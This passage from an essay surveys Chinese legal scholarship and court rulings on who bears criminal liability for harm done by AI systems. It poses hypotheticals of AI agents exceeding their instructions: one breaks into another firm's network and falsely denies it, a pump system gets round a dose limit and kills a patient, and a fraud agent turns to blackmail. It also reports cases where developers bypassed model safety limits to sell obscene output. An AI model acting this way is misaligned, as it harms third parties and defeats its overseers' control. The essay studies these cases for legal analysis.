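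She then asks whether lawyers should also draft rules for aliens, or for a real Iron Man produced by genetic engineering. The question exposes a fault in Liu Xianquan's maxim, which would justify preparing for anything unless he says how likely the danger has to be. But aliens are a poor comparison for AI, because companies are openly trying to build more autonomous machines and each new system gives some evidence of their progress.

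Her most damaging reply is that a strong AI more intelligent than any human would not accept rules written by today's jurists. By then, she says, the AI would be thinking about how to legislate for humans. Passing the law early would not help, because someone would still have to enforce it. This does not apply to every strong AI, since a machine could have a will of its own and still be easy for the police to seize and switch off. But Liu Xianquan's argument gets its force from the fear of a disaster involving machines that nobody can control, and a court could not carry out a sentence of deletion against those. His fears are a good reason to regulate developers before they build such machines, rather than to plan how to put the machines on trial.

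### Real danger without machine guilt

Liu Renwen grants that Liu Yanhong's critique gave the more radical AI scholars cause to reflect, but he thinks she went from one extreme to the other. He says that whether the danger exists does not depend on which remedy a state chooses. A state could punish a machine or, as he prefers, use a security measure (保安处分), which removes a danger without blaming anyone.

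He also defends proposals for new law. He thinks existing doctrine can deal with most harm by machines with little autonomy, but not with harm by highly autonomous ones. Where existing doctrine is inadequate, he argues, scholars should help the legislature write new rules. He agrees that criminal law should be restrained, but takes this to mean that the state must not punish excessively, not that the code should always be as short as possible.

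Liu Renwen's reply is a sound answer to anyone who thinks AI risk is a fantasy. But Liu Yanhong accepts that new technology may change what care people must take, and she wants lawyers to study this. The two disagree mainly about whether settled principles are enough to deal with such changes. Liu Renwen's reply also doesn't defend the question of machine guilt against the charge that it is a pseudo-problem, and he himself answers that question no.

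By 2026 prominent criminal lawyers held positions between the two. *利用人工智能实施刑事犯罪案件时有发生* ("Criminal Cases Involving the Use of AI Occur from Time to Time"; *Legal Daily*, July 2026) reported on a June conference co-hosted by Beijing Normal University, where scholars discussed the responsibility gap. Chen Wei of Southwest University of Political Science and Law told the newspaper that AI was blurring the tests for intent, conduct and causation, and that traditional doctrine did not fully fit such cases. The experts the newspaper interviewed still saw no need, for now, to revise the criminal code substantially.

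Zhou Guangquan (2026), in *人工智能时代的过失犯论* ("The Theory of Negligence in the Age of AI"), holds that AI cannot operate independently of people, so the law must deal with a mixture of human and machine conduct. This supports Liu Yanhong's focus on human duties. But Zhou Guangquan also considers solving problems more important than building a system, the reverse of Liu's priorities.

### Software that exceeds its instructions

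AI agents, which carry out a task by choosing a series of actions, are a harder test of Liu Yanhong's charges than a factory robot. Suppose a company asks an agent to test the security of a practice network. A configuration error also gives the agent access to the internet, and it breaks into another firm's computers to finish the task. Nobody at the company wanted or expected this.

An agent that works out how to enter a computer network is not repeating a set process, so it counts as autonomous under Liu Yanhong's own distinction. A scholar who wrote about such a case would therefore not just be relabelling automation. Lawyers would have to work out who was responsible for the break-in, whether or not they thought a machine could be guilty.

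However, the break-in would not show that the agent had a will of its own, because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had given it. A false denial afterwards would not settle the matter either. It would count against a human suspect because it suggests that the suspect knew the act was wrong, but a language model can produce a false statement without knowing this, so a court would need other evidence that it did. The configuration error would also give an investigator reason to look first for a person responsible.

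Some Chinese officials now speak of AI misconduct as a present risk. Zhong Ruiyou, the chief prosecutor of Jinhua in Zhejiang province, warns in *让人工智能在法治轨道上向善而行* ("Let AI Do Good on the Track of the Rule of Law", 2026) of AI that "causes trouble on its own" (自主闯祸) by producing illegal content without any clear unlawful instruction from a human. Zhong Ruiyou's example is a 2026 case in Shanghai, in which the defendants wrote and altered a chat application's system prompts, the standing instructions that shape its replies, to get round the model's safety limits. They then charged members for the pornographic conversations it generated. People had deliberately set the system up to behave this way, so the case illustrates Liu Yanhong's complaint about false labels better than it illustrates machine autonomy. Zhong Ruiyou proposes stricter duties for users, platforms and developers, and does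 not suggest prosecuting the machine.

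## Who answers for harm when the machine cannot

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to run its infusion pumps, the devices that feed drugs into a patient's bloodstream. The developer has instructed the system to relieve pain and never to exceed the dose a doctor prescribes. A patient is still in pain at the maximum dose. The system gives more of the same drug through a second pump, which has its own limit, and the patient dies.

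Neither camp in the Chinese debate would prosecute this system, because it has no will of its own and so counts as weak AI. Whether a court can convict a human depends on what the people who built and used it did. The developer may have skipped a routine test with two pumps that would have exposed the fault. Or the developer may have run every test that engineers then knew, and the nurses may have followed the manual, with none of them able to foresee what the system would do.

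### What counts as a gap

A responsibility gap in the strict sense arises only when the developer was careful, because then no human deserves blame for the death. Liu Renwen explains that, under a basic principle of modern criminal law, people answer only for their own blameworthy acts. A diligent developer whose product met every reasonable standard has committed no such act, so a conviction would violate the principle.

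Some warnings about a gap in liability describe a problem of proof. Zhong Ruiyou, a prosecutor in Jinhua, warns of a "vacuum" in which developers, operators and users blame one another and nobody can explain what the algorithm did. Better evidence would stop a developer who skipped testing from escaping liability, but it could not reveal a guilty person if the developer had been careful.

Zhong Ruiyou wants clear rules for presuming fault. These would help prosecute a developer who hid a skipped test, but they could also convict a careful developer who cannot explain its own system. Zhong also urges lawyers to give up the idea that responsibility requires fault. However, the people Zhong would hold responsible failed to take reasonable care, which is fault in the ordinary sense.

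### Intent, negligence or accident

Liu Xianquan proposes the most detailed rules for weak AI. He treats the maker of an ordinary robot like the maker of a kitchen knife, who is not liable for a stabbing. With weak AI, the developer's program determines much of what the machine can do, so he holds developers as well as users responsible. If they planned a crime together, the ordinary rules on joint crime apply; otherwise, liability depends on what each knew or should have known.

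| What happened | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|
| The developer built the system only for crime, and the user knew | Intentional crime | Intentional crime |
| The developer built the system only for crime, but the user thought it lawful | Intentional crime | Negligence if the user had a duty to foresee the harm, otherwise accident |
| The user misused a sound and lawful system | None | Intent or negligence |
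| The developer carelessly left a flaw, and the user knowingly exploited it | Negligence | Intentional crime |
| The developer carelessly left a flaw, and the user was careless too | Negligence | Negligence |
| The harm came from the limits of technology and causes that were hard to foresee | None | None |

The developer who skipped the pump test would be guilty of negligence, while the harm in the careful developer's case would be an accident. Liu Xianquan adds that negligence requires the breach of a duty of care set by law. He wants the law to set a high professional duty for designers, because AI is risky and few people understand it. Most users would have only an everyday duty of care, though a nurse could have a professional one, because he expects special rules for using AI in fields such as medicine. His answer therefore depends on regulations that do not yet exist. In 2019 he complained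 that China had no effective law for accidents involving self-driving cars.

He uses driverless cars as his main example. The existing offence of causing a serious traffic accident applies to people engaged in transport, but a driverless car carries only passengers, who are not to blame if they leave the controls alone. If the law required designers to ensure that the car obeyed traffic rules, he would hold the designer liable when it broke them. He argues that even a program malfunction is caused by an error or negligence in its design.

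A designer who makes an error that no competent colleague would have caught is not negligent, and Liu Xianquan's rules class the result as an accident. But if a court followed his car example literally, it would also convict the careful pump developer, only because the fault was in the program.

### Control over the risk

Zhou Guangquan, a professor at Tsinghua University, would judge developers by whether they could control the risk. His 2026 theory of negligence focuses on whether the developer could have avoided the result. The developer must also have been able to foresee at least a low-level danger, though it may be hard to specify. This need not be the particular accident, but a vague unease about the technology is not enough.

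A maker who can foresee that much has a duty to gather information about the risks and then build in measures to remove them. Those measures must be reasonable and systematic by the technical standards of the time.

Under Zhou Guangquan's theory, the pump developer would not need to have imagined the second pump, because it could have foreseen that a system told to relieve pain might find some way past a dose limit. It should then have found out how hospitals connect their pumps, and perhaps added a total limit for each patient that the software could not change. The developer who skipped the test failed in these duties. A developer who tested thoroughly but added no such limit might also be guilty, although Liu Xianquan's rules would probably acquit it. If the developer added a sound limit and the system still got round it, nobody would be guilty, so Zhou's theory narrows the liability gap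 without closing it.

He also limits liability through two established doctrines. Permitted risk protects people who take proper care in a useful but dangerous activity. The principle of trust lets them rely on others to do their part, so the developer could assume that nurses would connect the pumps according to the manual.

The theory's weak point is the word "reasonable". Nearly every AI developer can foresee some low-level danger, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A missing safeguard looks obvious after someone has died, so courts would need a standard that existed before the accident.

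### Making companies prevent the harm

Company rules could supply part of that standard. In *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* ("The Criminal-Law Assessment of AI from the Perspective of Criminal Compliance"), Yu Chong (2019) criticises colleagues for writing "science-fiction" criminal law about whether robots can be offenders. Yu wants the law to assess the conduct of the people who build and run AI, and to make their companies adopt internal compliance programmes to prevent crime.

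Under such a programme, the pump company would analyse the risks of its product and make senior managers responsible for dealing with them. Independent compliance staff would check the work, and employees could report dangers anonymously. The company would examine its training data for defects, test the algorithm before release and correct faults found in use. Yu Chong also wants AI companies to keep records, and points to German rules that require a black box in automated cars. Such records would help with Zhong Ruiyou's problem of proof.

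A company that had really carried out its programme would receive a lighter punishment or none. If the company was not at fault but a manager had ignored the programme, prosecutors would charge only the manager. Yu Chong cites the existing offence of refusing to perform network security management duties as evidence that criminal law can push companies to police themselves.

This incentive is weaker for the pump company than it looks, because the code does not extend the crime of causing death by negligence to units. Prosecutors could charge the engineers or managers with it, but not the company.

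Yu Chong also excludes risks that a company cannot make transparent or control, and treats harm caused by a user who is not at fault as an accident. Compliance might prevent many deaths, but it would not provide anyone to hold criminally liable when a death still occurred. Requiring algorithms to be explainable is also difficult, because even the makers of large neural networks cannot fully explain them. If courts applied the requirement strictly, companies could not lawfully sell many current systems, but if they applied it loosely, the scheme would not cover the failures that are hardest to explain.

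### Removing the danger without blame

Liu Renwen applies the ordinary rules of negligence to people who were careless. In his example, a surgical robot makes a mechanical error while replacing a hip, and the supervising doctor fails to notice in time to take over. The patient needs a second operation. Liu Renwen would convict the doctor of negligence, because proper supervision would have prevented the harm. He could likewise convict a nurse who was supposed to watch the pumps and didn't.

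If the humans involved were careful, Liu Renwen would apply a security measure to the machine. He draws on Huang Yunbo's theory of "technological social defence", which looks only at whether a technology has caused harm or is dangerous. He would allow the measure only if the system has seriously harmed people while operating autonomously and there is evidence that it will continue to do so. A judicial body would then hear technical experts and order measures to remove the danger.

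For the pump system, that could mean changing or deleting the program. Liu Xianquan proposes the same steps as penalties for strong AI, and his critics object that a machine cannot experience them as punishment. Liu Renwen avoids the objection by treating the system as a dangerous object, so the court would not have to decide whether it had a will or deserved punishment.

The measure would protect future patients but still leave nobody to blame for the first death. Liu Renwen accepts this and considers it an advantage that the court need not search for a responsible party. But if 200 hospitals use the same software, an order against one would achieve little, while an order against all could interrupt treatment and deprive blameless hospitals of their property. A health regulator with the power to recall products might handle this better than a criminal court.

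### An actor that is not an offender

Wu Yisen (2025), in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* ("The Behavioral Subject Theory Approach to Liability Attribution for AI-Related Crimes"), seeks a position between the affirmative view, which treats AI as an offender, and the view that AI is a tool. Wu objects that the affirmative view gives no way to determine when it starts to apply, and that the tool view does not adequately account for the machine's autonomy. Wu's solution is to separate committing an act from being responsible for it.

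Under existing law, if an adult sends a nine-year-old to steal a phone, the child carries out the theft but is too young to be liable, and the court convicts the adult. In Wu Yisen's theory, an AI could likewise be an acting subject without the capacity for criminal responsibility, but only if it had autonomous awareness at the time of the act and its conduct had the same social significance as a human act.

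If AI agents were treated as acting subjects, courts could use the rules for crimes with several participants, including the rule on a participant who goes beyond the common plan. Suppose a fraudster tells an AI agent to trick people out of money, and the agent blackmails one of them on its own initiative. The court could ask whether the blackmail went beyond the plan and whether the fraudster should answer for it. If the agent is only a tool, the blackmail looks like the fraudster's own act.

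The pump case involves no criminal plan, so the court would turn to the rules on negligent supervision, which Wu Yisen also mentions. Of the two developers, only the one that skipped the test supervised its system badly.

Yet Wu Yisen writes that, until the legislature recognises AI as responsible, the people behind it must bear "vicarious liability" (替代责任). In civil law this usually means answering for someone else's wrong without being at fault, as an employer does for an employee. Taken literally, it would close the gap by convicting careful developers, but Article 16 rules that out for unforeseeable harm. Since the stated aim is to determine each party's responsibility more accurately, Wu Yisen may only mean that people answer for their own part in what the AI did, which would leave the gap open.

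The requirement of awareness is a bigger problem, because nobody has shown that a pump system, or any other AI, is aware. A court therefore could not tell when Wu Yisen's theory starts to apply, which is also a defect of the affirmative view.

### The cases that courts have decided

In the best-known Chinese prosecutions of AI developers, the defendants wanted the harmful output. On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court decided the appeal in the chat-app case that Zhong Ruiyou had cited as an example of AI causing trouble on its own. The *Yangtse Evening Post* (2026) gives the facts in *"国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案"二审宣判* ("Appeal Verdict in 'China's First Obscenity Case against an AI Service Provider'"). The defendants launched the app, Alienchat, in 2023, using a language model from abroad whose limits they had bypassed. It had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying,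 and took in more than 3.6 million yuan. An examination ordered by the police found that 3,618 of 12,495 chats by 150 randomly chosen paying users, or 29 per cent, were obscene.

In September 2025 the trial court convicted two defendants of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced them to four years and 18 months in prison. Both appealed. The appeal court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit but left the sentences unchanged, according to a defence lawyer. The *Beijing News* (2026) reports the same outcome in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* ("Appeal Verdict in China's First Case of AI Developers Sentenced for Obscenity").

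A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, explained why a developer counts as the producer of what an AI generates. *Legal Daily* (November 2026) describes the case in *"训练"AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* ("Developers Sentenced for 'Training' an AI Model to Output Obscene Images for Profit"). Six people had removed a model's safety limits and sold a service that made more than 370,000 images. They argued that the users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, which gave the defendants substantial control over the output. It imposed prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

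Control also matters in Zhou Guangquan's theory, but the Yuyao court used it to decide who had made the images, not whether anyone had been careless. The defendants had removed safeguards to get the output they sold. The pump developer, by contrast, had forbidden the overdose, so neither judgment helps much in deciding its case.

### The Supreme People's Court's guidance

China has no dedicated AI statute, as the Supreme People's Court (2026) noted in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, its announcement of new Opinions on AI disputes. The Opinions took effect on 7 September 2026 and give judges 24 articles of guidance based on existing law. They mainly concern civil disputes, according to *技术不是"免责牌"* ("Technology Is No 'Exemption Card'") in the court's newspaper, *People's Court Daily* (2026).

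In those disputes, a person who causes harm with AI is liable only if at fault, unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumes fault. A company that offers generative AI must act once someone notifies it that the output violates their rights, and it may be liable without notice if the violation was obvious. In driver-assistance cases, a victim can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer if a defect and the driver's fault together caused the damage (CCTV News, 2026, *最高法发文明确"AI换脸拟声"等案件裁判规则*). In copyright cases, liability must match each party's control and duty of care (*China Youth Daily*, 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*).

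Civil law can therefore apply where criminal law cannot. The Civil Code makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, so the patient's family might obtain compensation even from the careful developer. The family would still have to show that the system was defective, which the developer would dispute if the system had passed every known test.

Only Article 20 deals with crimes committed using AI. The drafters added it after the court's adjudication committee asked for a firmer stand on such crimes. *People's Court Daily* gives the example of a driver who switches on driver assistance, uses a privately fitted accessory to evade its monitoring, and causes an accident. The Opinions call for severe punishment of deliberate crimes and for caution towards innovative conduct in research and use. They do not specify when a developer's mistake becomes criminal negligence.

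### The experts' preference for small changes

The academics *Legal Daily* interviewed about the June 2026 conference at Beijing Normal University were also cautious and saw no present need for a major revision of criminal law. Chen Jingchun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law thinks existing rules can already apply to developers and deployers who neglect their duties and cause serious harm. They also cover new methods of crime such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by feeding it false training data.

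Chen Wei would divide responsibility by how strongly each person contributed to the harm. Developers come first because they control the model and its training data. Platforms and owners who failed to supervise the AI usually come next, with lighter sentences for negligence. A user who gives an AI fixed instructions is fully responsible for what it passively generates. If the user lets it act autonomously and it exceeds the instructions, Chen Wei would hold the user responsible only for foreseeable harm, with a lighter sentence for the excess. That lighter sentence is hard to reconcile with Article 16, because unforeseeable harm is not a crime and so cannot be sentenced at all.

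Chen Wei admits that the law of causation needs work. Courts ask whether an act caused the harm but do not measure its share, so a case with several human and machine causes may end with nobody liable. Chen Wei proposes refining the rules for judging how much each cause contributed. A separate proposal, for regulating AI in general, would make safety assessments and algorithm registration compulsory and limit prosecution to serious violations that cause grave harm. A developer who skipped the assessment could then face charges. Chen Wei insists that responsibility must ultimately fall on persons or units, but under these criteria nobody would be responsible if the developer was careful.
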